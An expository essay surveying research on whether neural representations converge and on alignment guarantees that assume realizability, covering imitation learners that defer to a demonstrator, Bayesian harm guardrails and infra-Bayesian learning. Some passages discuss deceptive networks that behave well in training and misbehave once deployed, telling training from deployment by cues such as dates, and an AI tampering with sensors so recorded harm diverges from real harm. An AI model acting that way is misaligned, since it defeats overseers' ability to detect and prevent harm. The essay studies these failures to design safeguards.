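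"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for only a few, larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and networks tend toward simple solutions. The argument for honest reporters also depends on this last premise.

They also prove convergence in an idealized world. Some networks learn by distinguishing inputs that occur close together in time from random pairs. For the best such network f, and for inputs a and b,

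f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If two inputs occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, for example, the logarithm is about 2.08. Now suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one image and one caption, and that no two events share either. Images and captions then have the same probabilities of occurring together, so a network trained on images and one trained on captions end up with the same inner products.

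Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this condition fails in practice. For example, a photograph can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a caption can't convey everything about a total eclipse. It also fails for the diamond in the vault. If a thief tampers with the camera well enough, the footage is the same whether or not the diamond is stolen, and the proof gives no reason to expect a network trained on that footage to distinguish the two cases.

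### Correcting for chance

Larger networks can get higher CKA scores even if they have nothing in common. In a finite sample, any coordinate of one network has a small accidental correlation with any coordinate of another. CKA adds up these correlations, so more coordinates raise the score, while more inputs lower it by making each correlation smaller. For two sets of random noise, each with d dimensions and n inputs, CKA averages about d/(d + n). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.11 for 128 dimensions, 0.5 for 1,024 and 0.89 for 8,192. The chance level of neighbor overlap does not depend on d.

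Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify this bias and another that comes from model depth. Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. This gives 900 chances of a high score for two 30-layer models and 3,600 for two 60-layer models.

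The team, based at the Swiss university EPFL, corrects for both biases by measuring what chance alone would produce:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and take the maximum, T.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one, using the same shuffle for every layer, and compute the maximum again. Repeat this many times.
3. Put the real score and the shuffled ones in order, and let τ be the score 95% of the way up the list. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st lowest of 201 scores.
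4. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes about 0.14, while a perfect score stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of Wikipedia data as the original study. The correlation between the language model's ability and CKA fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation with Procrustes distance, another global measure, fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation with neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85, but the distances to the shared neighbors differed between models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other.

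### Is the remaining agreement local, global or coarse?

The correction may have removed a real global trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the pair of layers with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold, even if the real maximum comes from a different pair. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between a language model's size and its similarity to vision models. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibrating the maximum changed the trend in CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, it changed only from 0.93 to 0.89. When they fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or end of each network, calibration didn't reverse the trend in any of the four families they studied.

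They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The trends in their results are also fragile. At the middle layer, normalizing the activations differently changed the BLOOMZ family's trend from 0.70 to −1.00. Two of the families had only three model sizes, too few to establish a trend.

The evidence for local convergence has a different weakness, because 1,024 items are too few to test fine distinctions. A photograph of a car may have another car as its neighbor in both models only because the set contains few cars. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) added millions of items. The nearest neighbor could then be a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car in the language model. Overlap among the ten nearest neighbors fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs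 of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets.

Overlap between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew when the number of neighbors was kept at 1% of the items. Shi and colleagues reply that the collapse is therefore at least partly a change of scale, because ten neighbors cover a much smaller region in a larger collection. This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion that the models share broad categories but organize the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing information in the captions doesn't explain the whole difference. Alignment often depends on details like those that distinguish a diamond from a good replica in the same broad category.

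*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agreement about which items are related does extend to the global scale. The paper links the items in each model with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects them all, and counts the links that both models share. This overlap survived calibration and generally rose with model capacity, but it weakened when the links also had to match in length. However, every such tree includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbor. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the shared ones, so comparing the trees mostly repeats the local measurement.

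### Do the same features recur across training runs?

Two networks with a CKA of 1 may still share no individual features, because rotating all the points mixes the coordinates but leaves CKA unchanged. People who want to find "diamond" inside a network need to identify a particular direction or unit. Researchers therefore also look for a dictionary of features, a list of units or directions that each respond to one kind of thing, and check whether separately trained networks share the same entries.

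Huh and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dravid and colleagues that found "Rosetta Neurons", single units that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models. This is direct evidence that some entries in the dictionary recur. But the study looked for matches, and the share of each network's units without a counterpart matters just as much to anyone who hopes to rely on the dictionary.

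A linear autoencoder shows why training data alone may not determine the entries. It compresses an input to a short list of numbers and reconstructs the input from them, using only weighted sums. Doubling one number and halving the weights applied to it leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the data can't determine how large that number should be. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of these networks with ordinary gradient descent. At every finite sample size, none of the 48 pairs met the study's standards for agreement on neighbors, distances or CKA. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably when trained on at least 4,096 examples.

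The agreement therefore came from the training method, and more data would not have produced it. Weight decay fixes the distances in this model but still allows rotations, so it doesn't fix the individual features. Image classifiers agreed somewhat more than the theory suggested. With 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbors even without weight decay, contrary to what Shi and colleagues had predicted in their preregistration.

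### Comparisons with brains and people

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. The vision models received the same photographs, and the language models received captions. Models that performed better resembled the brain more, with a correlation between performance and similarity of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. The similarity scores themselves were low, below about 0.25 for every language model and 0.1 for every vision model.

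Shen and colleagues measured similarity with CKA. Better language models tend to be wider, and width raises CKA even without real similarity, so the correlation between performance and resemblance to the brain is convincing only to the extent that it survives a correction for width. They also found that this resemblance appeared early in training, before performance improved. Their 2025 preprint suggested that the resemblance may be a necessary step toward higher ability. The ICML version of *Alignment between Brains and AI* more cautiously calls it an early correlate of learning. It adds that the scans recorded responses to images, so the language results concern the meaning of what people saw.

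*Convergent transformations of visual representation in brains and models* (2025) traces how the brain processes a scene along two pathways, one for the scene's structure and one for its social and biological content. The successive layers of vision networks matched this organization, but those of language models did not. A model can therefore resemble the brain's response to a scene without processing the scene in a similar way.

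Similar representations also don't guarantee similar judgments. Li, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, tested over 200 networks alongside macaques, American adults and children, and members of the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of Bolivia. Each task required choosing which option matched a sample, based on what images depict, how regular shapes are, or how things relate to one another. As the tasks became more abstract, the choices of both networks and macaques diverged further from those of adult humans. Yet the networks' internal representations shared structure with those of every human group.

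The match with human concepts is closer for colors. Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that language models arrange color words much as people perceive the colors, with similar shades close together. They got roughly the same arrangement by counting which colors occur together in photographs.

### Does human text explain the resemblance?

Training on human text probably explains part of the resemblance. CLIP, a vision model trained on images with captions, matched language models better than other vision models did, and the match weakened after further training on image categories alone. Li and colleagues found that language supervision affects how closely networks match people. Koepke and colleagues expect models that learn from overlapping internet data to agree on broad categories.

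But some resemblance arises without text. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2026) studies vision models that learn from images without labels. It reports that the representations these models acquired last matched the parts of the cortex that expand most during human development. People still influence such models indirectly, by choosing what to photograph and by using cameras that record the three color bands suited to human eyes, which may help explain the result about colors.

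A better test uses data that depend less on human perception. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes seven models trained independently to predict how atoms interact. Each model had its own internal coordinates, but when researchers mapped them into a common space, all seven organized the chemical elements in the same periodic pattern. This supports convergence for chemistry, where the pattern is a strong regularity in the physical world. It provides little evidence about concepts such as consent or fairness, which models learn mostly from what people have written.

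### Which kind of resemblance does a guarantee need?

Models can resemble one another, resemble brains, and hold a usable version of a particular human concept. A guarantee that people can instruct an AI system in terms of "diamond" requires a usable concept, meaning one that people can find in the model and that stays accurate in situations where they could be fooled.

A high similarity score doesn't establish that two networks share a particular human concept. Suppose each network has 100 independent yes/no features of equal strength, and 99 of them are the same. The first network's remaining feature is whether the diamond is in the vault, and the second's is unrelated. With enough inputs, their CKA is 0.99, although the second network has no concept of the diamond's location. A low score doesn't rule out a shared concept either. If the diamond's location is the only feature the networks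 share, their CKA is 0.01, but a probe can read it from both.

Resemblance between models would still be useful, because a method for locating a concept in one model might work in others. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* notes that the Platonic hypothesis had raised hopes that advanced systems would become easier to compare, combine or align. The disagreement over distances and fine details makes these benefits less likely to come automatically.

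Resemblance to brains could even favor the wrong reporter. If a thief fools everyone watching the footage, the viewers' brains represent the diamond as safe. A network that matched those brains perfectly would contain the same false belief, which is what a human simulator reports. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the underlying problem that the Platonic hypothesis has no criterion for what a representation is about. Without one, "the diamond is safe" and "the diamond looks safe" are equally good descriptions of any representation that matches both in the test data.

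### What would refute convergence?

The Platonic hypothesis doesn't specify a measure, a rate of convergence or a final level of agreement, so if it fails on one measure, its defenders can choose another. A narrower prediction, that language models become more similar to vision models as they improve, is easier to test. Koepke and colleagues checked whether the rising trend in the original study held for newer language models. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend line predicted the new models' similarity to vision models less accurately than their average similarity did. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued. These results count against a steady rise in similarity with reasoning ability, at least for the fixed set of vision models they used. Better vision models might restore the trend.

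Experimenters would have to test a particular concept to refute the claim on which a guarantee depends. They could reuse the simulated vault, but train several kinds of network, without human text, to predict what happens when someone reaches for the diamond. The claim might be that in every network that predicts this almost perfectly, a probe fitted only to scenes with accurate camera footage also works when the camera has been tampered with. A single such network would refute the claim if the probe's output matched the false footage instead of what was actually in the vault.

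## What do guarantees assume when they assume the truth is among the hypotheses?

The convergence conjectures are about what learners represent, whereas other proposed guarantees assume realizability, which means that the learner's hypotheses include the truth. One theorem that needs this assumption is about an AI system that imitates a person, and another is about a system that estimates the risk of harm. The assumption is almost never exactly true, so the value of such theorems depends on what happens when it is slightly false.

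For a class of functions, realizability means that some function in the class gives the right answer for every input. A Bayesian learner has a prior, which weights each hypothesis by how much the learner believes it before seeing any data. Each hypothesis is a probability distribution over possible sequences of observations, and realizability means that the distribution that actually produces the observations has a weight above zero. The essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses the standard term for such a prior, a prior with a "grain of truth".

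### What a grain of truth provides

A Bayesian learner predicts with a mixture, the average of its hypotheses' predictions weighted by its belief in each. If hypothesis ν has weight w_ν and gives the sequence x a probability of ν(x), the mixture gives it

ξ(x) = Σ w_ν ν(x).

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one term. If μ is the true distribution and w is its weight, then ξ(x) ≥ w μ(x).

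Log loss, which is −ln p for an outcome given probability p, adds up over a sequence to −ln of the probability of the whole sequence. Taking logarithms of the inequality therefore gives

(mixture's total loss) − (truth's total loss) ≤ ln(1/w).

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) uses this bound to show that the mixture's predictions rapidly approach the true probabilities. Unlike the Occam bound, this bound doesn't require independent observations.

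The bound also doesn't depend on the number of predictions. If w is 2^−100, a weight that a prior over programs might give to one 100-bit program, the total excess is at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69.3 nats (units of log loss). Over a million predictions, that averages at most about 0.00007 nats each. If the truth is deterministic, its own loss is zero, so the bound covers the mixture's entire loss. The mixture loses at least ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, whenever it gives the actual outcome a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 100 times.

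One way to secure realizability is to make the hypothesis class very large. *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction* says that the assumption is not a serious constraint if the class contains all computable distributions, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concludes that the bounds then hold in any computable environment. But no computer can calculate the mixture over that class, so any practical learner has to use a smaller one, which may leave out the truth.

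### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Misspecification is the failure of realizability. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and a learner considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.1 and that it is 0.8. The learner starts with equal belief in both. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.8 by 0.8/0.1, or 8, and each tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The expected gain in log-odds per toss is

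½ ln 8 + ½ ln(2/9) ≈ 0.29 nats.

After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds are about 3 trillion to one in favor of the hypothesis that the probability of heads is 0.8. More tosses make the learner more certain but no more accurate. It will accept a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $2 on tails because it expects to gain 40 cents a toss, but it will lose 50 cents a toss on average.

The learner settles on 0.8 because that hypothesis has the smaller expected log loss. Its expected loss is 0.22 nats per toss above the truth's, compared with 0.51 for the other hypothesis. If either hypothesis had been true, the mixture's total excess loss could not have exceeded ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but here it grows without limit.

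Agnostic learning drops the realizability assumption and guarantees only that the learner does almost as well as the best available hypothesis. The mixture already meets this standard, because ξ(x) ≥ w_ν ν(x) for every hypothesis ν, true or false, and every sequence x. The coin learner's total log loss is therefore at most 0.69 nats more than that of the 0.8 hypothesis, but the learner still loses 50 cents a toss.

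For classes of functions, the agnostic guarantee also takes more data. With 2^1000 functions and 99% confidence, the standard bound requires about 14 million examples to come within one percentage point of the best function's error rate. If one of the functions is exactly right, the Occam bound requires about 69,800 examples for 99% accuracy.

Misspecification does less damage in other cases. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a learner that believes a coin has some fixed bias and initially considers every bias equally likely. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the learner's probability of heads approaches one half, which matches the frequency but misses the pattern. If the coin instead produces one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the learner ends each run giving a probability of about 2/3 to that run's outcome, just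 as the coin switches to the other. It then favors the wrong outcome for roughly the first third of the next run, which is twice as long.

### Imitation that asks for help

An AI system that imitates a trustworthy person well enough should be about as safe as that person. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves a version of this for an imitator that can ask the person, called the demonstrator, to take over. Its theorem covers environments that never restart, while earlier theorems covered only those that do, like a driving simulator that supplies a new car after every crash.

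The imitator chooses each action as follows:

1. It updates its belief in each model of the demonstrator, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps any whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models it kept gives to that action.
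4. It asks the demonstrator to choose with whatever probability is left over.

Suppose the imitator has kept two models of a loan officer. One gives approval a probability of 0.9 and rejection 0.1, and the other gives 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator approves with probability 0.6, rejects with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. If the models agreed completely, it would never ask.

Cohen and colleagues assume realizability (their Assumption 1). If the true model has prior weight w, then with probability at least 1 − α/w the imitator keeps it at every step. While it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it never takes an action on its own that the demonstrator would certainly avoid. They also prove that the probability of asking the demonstrator shrinks toward zero, and that events sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator remain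 unlikely under the imitator. This last result requires that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action the same way whoever chose it.

If the true model is missing, the models can all make the same wrong prediction. Suppose every model predicts a pharmacist's decisions from the prescription alone, but the real pharmacist also refuses the rare customer who seems confused. After thousands of ordinary prescriptions, the models agree that the pharmacist almost always fills them, so the imitator will usually serve a confused customer without asking.

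Even when realizability holds, the proven limits are very loose. In a simulated travel agency, the imitator had 531,441 models of the agent, one of them correct. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 questions, and no client quit. The theorem limits the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about 10^50 here. The bound on unlikely events is informative (below 1) only if an event's probability under the demonstrator is less than about e^(−6×10^16). Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w a weakness and acknowledge that realizability is infeasible in many contexts, because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly.

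### The price of a small prior weight

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post announcing the paper, Paul Christiano argued that the number of questions must grow in proportion to 1/w in the worst case, where w is the true model's weight. Suppose there are N equally likely models, one of them correct, and N decisions. On one decision, all the wrong models output the same catastrophic action and only the correct model differs. On each of the others, a single wrong model differs from all the rest. Because exactly one model differs every time, the learner can't identify the dangerous decision and has to ask about all N. Christiano thought w was probably below 2^(−10^14), which would make the number of questions impractical.

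Michael Cohen accepted that the worst case was possible but found it far-fetched, because most wrong models should make mistakes early, and many should do so at the same time. A question that divides the models evenly eliminates half of them.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on learning theory for alignment, sketched a method that exploits this. Suppose all the malign models together have prior weight at most ε, and the true model has at least δ. If the models that predict one action outweigh those that predict the other by more than ε, the malign ones can't be responsible for the result, so the learner acts, and otherwise it asks. It asks roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions in total, which is on the order of a thousand when ε = 2^−20 and δ = 2^−30.

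Christiano agreed that this settled the matter for Bayesian predictors and deterministic demonstrators, but he gave significant probability to ε/δ being 2^100 or more. So besides realizability, the truth must have a reasonable weight compared with hypotheses that would deliberately mislead the learner.

### Realizability or gradient descent?

Kosoy and Evan Hubinger disagreed about what would stop the imitation result from applying to real systems. Hubinger blamed the training method. Exact Bayesian inference takes too much computation, so developers will use gradient descent, which he thought behaves more like a search for the single most probable model. The imitator is safe because it keeps many models and the true one can always block an action, a safeguard that training a single network doesn't provide.

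Kosoy replied that any effective learning algorithm must approximate Bayesian inference in some sense, and that training from several random starting points might produce the necessary variety of models. Hubinger expected networks trained in the same way to be too similar to provide that variety.

She then suggested training a network entirely on artificial environments drawn from a simplicity prior. The network would earn a reward for accurate predictions but not for asking the user. If the real world is like another draw from that prior, a network that predicts safely in nearly all the artificial environments will very probably do so in the real one. A deceptive network couldn't behave well in training and then misbehave once deployed, because deployment would look like more training.

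Hubinger thought that any system capable of useful work could tell the difference, for example by reading the date in text from the internet. He also thought that the existence of a correct model was little comfort if training found a deceptive one more easily. Kosoy answered that his objection assumed realizability was false, so he should concede that the main weakness was realizability, not the difference between deep learning and Bayesian inference. Hubinger agreed that realizability was the difficulty under her definition, but he seriously questioned whether such an assumption would hold in practice.

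Her definition is stronger than the paper's Assumption 1. The imitation theorem requires only that the true model have some positive weight, while she treats the real world as a draw from the prior used for training. Under the weaker definition, both objections hold, since a Bayesian learner can fail because the truth is missing from its hypotheses, and gradient descent can fail even when the truth is available, by settling on another function that fits the same data. A guarantee for a trained network would then need a premise about inductive bias as well as realizability.

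### Bounding the probability of harm

The same idea can support a guardrail, a check that blocks an AI agent's proposed action if the risk is too high. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a committee whose members have different theories of the world, all equally compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The committee's average estimate of the risk may be too low if that member is in the minority, but the highest estimate can't be too low because it is at least as high as that member's.

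Since theories are not equally plausible in practice, the guardrail gives more weight to those that have predicted the data better. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the true theory eventually has more weight than any other. From then on, the theory with the highest product of weight and estimated risk can't underestimate the risk, because a theory with no more weight than the true one can match its product only by estimating at least as much risk. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data this requires.

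When observations aren't independent, the true theory may never dominate, but it probably won't disappear either. Bengio and colleagues use the fact that 1 divided by the truth's current weight never increases in expectation, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the truth's weight therefore never falls below δw, where w is its starting weight. If α is less than δw, the imitator's rule for keeping models also keeps the true theory, so the highest risk estimate among the remaining theories is at least the true risk.

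For example, let w be 0.01 and δ be 0.05, so that α must be below 0.0005. Suppose three theories remain:

| Current weight | Estimated risk of harm |
|---|---|
| 0.949 | 0.1% |
| 0.050 | 2% |
| 0.001 | 60% |

The weighted average is about 0.25%, so a guardrail that tolerates a 1% risk would allow the action if it used the average but block it if it used the highest estimate.

With a smaller w, the guardrail must include less plausible theories, any of which can block an action. Bengio and colleagues observed this in a simulation where an agent chose among ten actions and an episode ended in an explosion if the reward exceeded a threshold. The agent's prior covered all 1,024 possible reward rules, so realizability held by design. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, but when α was close to 1 it rarely rejected any, and explosions were frequent. With values in between,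 it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk.

The coin example, with tails as the harmful outcome, shows how the guardrail can fail without realizability. After 100 fair tosses with 50 heads, the hypothesis that tails has probability 0.9 has a weight of about 3 × 10^−13, which is far too small for the guardrail to keep it at α = 0.0005. The guardrail then estimates the risk at 20% when it is really 50%.

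The problem of honest reporting also arises here. Under one theory, the harm variable indicates whether harm has occurred, while under another it indicates whether harm has been recorded. The two make the same predictions until the recording system first fails, and after that the data favor the theory about records. Bengio and colleagues don't expect the true theory to prevail, even if there have been no recording errors so far. With a small enough α, however, the guardrail will probably still include both theories when the first chance to tamper arises. If tampering counts as harm under the true theory, the guardrail can block the attempt.

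### An agent inside the world it models

Some learners can't satisfy realizability whatever prior they use. Suppose a device runs an exact copy of a predictor and produces whichever of two outcomes the copy assigns the lower probability. The predictor always gives the actual outcome a probability of one half or less, so it loses at least 0.693 nats each time. If the predictor were a Bayesian mixture that gave this device a weight of 2^−100, its total loss could never exceed 69.3 nats, but it would exceed that after 101 predictions. The same contradiction arises for any positive weight, so the predictor's hypotheses can't include an exact description of the device.

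*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls the general problem irreflexivity, meaning that an agent can't specify a hypothesis with greater computational complexity than its own. A complete model of a world that contains the agent would have to reproduce the agent's computation and everything else in that world. An agent that modifies itself has the same problem, and so do two agents that try to model each other, because a perfect model of the other agent would include a perfect model of the agent doing the modeling.

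*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* replies that this isn't a problem for imitation, because the imitator can be larger than the demonstrator and doesn't have to model the whole world. Even an agent that did have to model the whole world could leave itself out. It could model only what is outside its computer, on the assumption that the computer's walls hold, and this model would be as true as any other as long as they do. This solves the problem of the agent's own hardware, but a copy of the agent running elsewhere is part of the outside world, which the agent still has to model.

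One reader of the essay on Bayesianism objected that learning doesn't always require simulating the world. Suppose a learner must find out whether a function returns the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other, or of the largest group with no connections between them. Both sizes are hard to compute in general. But the learner can identify the function with a single query, because for a fully connected network of n points the first function returns n and the second returns 1. Kosoy accepted the example but called such cases contrived. She found it extremely implausible that anyone could specify a hypothesis class that is feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the universe.

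### Can realizability be tested?

Realizability is easy to refute for a short list of hypotheses. If 1,000 tosses include 500 heads, a count that low has probability below 10^−96 under the 0.8 hypothesis, and a count that high is even less likely under the 0.1 hypothesis. The claim that some neural network of a given size describes the world exactly is much harder to refute, because that requires ruling out every such network. Present data also can't reveal an error that hasn't yet affected any observation. In the diamond vault, hypotheses that all assume accurate camera footage would pass every test until a thief tampered with the camera.

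For real environments, the useful question is whether the premise is false in a way that affects the guarantees. Both alignment results could still hold if the hypotheses don't include the exact truth. The guardrail needs only one surviving theory that doesn't underestimate the risk, and the imitator needs only one surviving model that makes dangerous actions no more likely than the demonstrator does.

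However, the theorems protect only the true hypothesis from elimination. A false but suitably cautious hypothesis may be eliminated because another false one fits ordinary data slightly better. If its log loss is just 0.001 nats higher per observation, the odds against it grow by a factor of about 10^43 over 100,000 observations. In the coin example, the data eliminated the only hypothesis that didn't underestimate the harm. An approximately correct class is therefore safe only if the surviving approximations estimate harm accurately or overestimate it.

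Cohen and colleagues leave approximate realizability to future work, but they find it plausible that the imitator will rarely cause a bad event if the best available approximation of the demonstrator rarely does. Bengio and colleagues list, as one of their open problems, how to derive bounds from partial theories that explain only some of the evidence, so that no single hypothesis has to describe the whole world correctly.

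## Can guarantees survive when no hypothesis is exactly true?

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning in which every hypothesis may be partial. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed it as part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a research program she first described in 2018. The agenda's aim is to prove how well an AI agent must perform in an unknown environment, under assumptions stated in advance. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her overview of the program, also sketches a hypothetical protocol for making an agent reliably learn its user's values and act on them.

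Kosoy objects that Bayesian agents are certain of something false. They consider only hypotheses simple enough to compute, so they assign probability one to the world being that simple. The problem is worse when the environment contains other learners. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. The strategy that does well against everything in H may lie outside H, in which case a player who adopts it makes the other's assumption false. Agnostic learning avoids the assumption, but Kosoy and Pathak note that in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, agnostic guarantees usually require an infeasible amount of data.

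### Sets of distributions

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. The distributions may differ on anything the hypothesis leaves open, and convexity means the set contains every weighted average of its members. The agent judges each policy by its expected value under the member least favorable to that policy, and chooses the policy with the highest such value. It doesn't assign probabilities to the members.

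*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well the robot's own movements and the objects it handles, but only a set of distributions fits people's behavior, partly because people react to what the robot has done.

For a smaller example, suppose an agent has to predict a long sequence of bits and knows only that every even-numbered bit is 0. Its credal set contains every distribution over sequences that obey this rule. The agent can get all the even bits right, so its policies differ only in how they handle the odd ones:

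| Policy for the odd bits | Least favorable odd bits | Expected share of all bits predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess 0 | All 1s | 50% |
| Guess 0 with probability 0.7 | All 1s | 65% |
| Flip a fair coin | Any | 75% |

The coin is right half the time whatever the odd bits are, so the agent is guaranteed 75% in expectation. A Bayesian who believed the odd bits were fair coin flips would expect 75% from all three policies and might choose the first. The infra-Bayesian guarantee doesn't require a description of the odd bits, which could come from a process too complex for the agent to compute. But it does require that the odd bits not depend on how the agent's coin lands. If they did, every odd-numbered guess could be wrong, and the agent would be guaranteed only 50%.

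*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a bet in which choosing for the worst case protects the agent. There are two yes/no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. An opponent picks one and offers to pay $1.10 for a right answer and collect $1 for a wrong one. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks the bet is at least fair and accepts. The opponent knows the answers and can predict Bob's, so it picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would have been right on both, which has probability 1/4, so he loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. An infra-Bayesian's credal set includes this way of picking questions, so she refuses to bet. If she had a coin that the opponent couldn't predict, she could answer at random and gain 5 cents on average.

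An agent that updates a credal set by conditioning each distribution in it can abandon a plan it made earlier. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and the agent wins $1 if it is yellow. Otherwise, the agent learns that it isn't yellow and bets $1 on red or black. Before the draw, planning to bet on black is better in the worst case, because the ball is black or yellow with probability exactly 2/3, while the probability that it is red or yellow might be only 1/3. But after the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow and conditions each distribution on that fact, the lowest probability is 0 for black and 1/3 for red, so it bets on red instead.

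Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* how infra-Bayesian updating prevents this. For each distribution, the agent stores the value that distribution gave to the outcomes that have been ruled out, and adds it when comparing bets. If a distribution gives black probability b, it gives yellow 2/3 − b. A bet on black is then worth b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3 under every distribution. A bet on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − b), which can be as low as 1/3, so the agent still bets on black, as it planned.

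### Regret against a partial hypothesis

An agent that has to learn starts with a class of hypotheses and doesn't know which are true. A partial hypothesis is true if the environment always behaves in a way that it allows, so several can be true at once. Let h(x) be the credal set that hypothesis h gives for the outcome of action x, and let r be the reward. The value that h guarantees per round is

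V_h = max over x of (min over P in h(x) of E_P[r]).

The regret after T rounds, if h is true, is

R_T = T·V_h − (expected total reward).

In the bit example, suppose each correct prediction earns 1 and the agent can flip a coin to predict the odd bits. The hypothesis then guarantees an expected reward of 0.75 per bit, or 750 over 1,000 bits, so an agent with an expected 720 correct predictions has a regret of 30.

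This measure compares the agent with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the environment will do within the limits that hypothesis sets. Low regret on every hypothesis in the class therefore means the agent does about as well as the best guarantee from any true hypothesis in the class. Suppose the class also contains the hypothesis that every even bit is 0 and every odd bit whose position is divisible by 3 is 1. If that is also true, four of every six bits are predictable and the guarantee rises to 5/6, or about 83%.

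Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if some algorithm keeps the regret over T rounds below a constant times T^p, for some p less than 1, on every hypothesis in the class. The regret per round then shrinks toward zero as T grows. If the regret is √T, for instance, the regret per round is 0.001 after a million rounds.

### What has been proved

The simplest positive results concern bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses among actions, called arms, and earlier choices don't affect what an arm can produce later. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi gives a short argument that classes of bandits are always learnable in the weaker sense that average regret vanishes as the agent's expected lifespan grows. The agent plays whichever arm has had the best average result so far, and tries the others less and less often. The environment may make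 an arm look good for a while, but the agent switches once that arm's average falls below what another arm guarantees.

Kosoy extended learnability to environments with finitely many hidden states, as long as the agent can always get from any state to any other. That condition excludes traps, which are actions with irreversible consequences. For example, one hypothesis might say that moving left first leads to permanent success and moving right leads to permanent failure, while another says the reverse. No policy has low regret under both hypotheses. Classical learning theory has the same limitation, and infra-Bayesianism is not meant to remove it. The limitation is serious for AI safety because the worst outcomes are irreversible.

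Appel and Kosoy found a general criterion for learnability, based on how much reward a learner can still miss when its actions distinguish the hypotheses only to within a small distance ε. If this missed reward shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the learner's prediction errors accumulate more slowly than the number of rounds T, the hypothesis class is learnable. If the missed reward shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can learn the class.

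For finite classes, the prediction method works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits when the hypothesis is true and the market's odds conflict with it. Another bettor profits when the odds overestimate the agent's reward. The odds are set so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. No bettor can then profit forever, so both kinds of error must stay small.

They apply this to tasks with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, in which the environment may choose each transition from an unknown credal set. Over T episodes, the regret is at most about

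√(H²S³AT),

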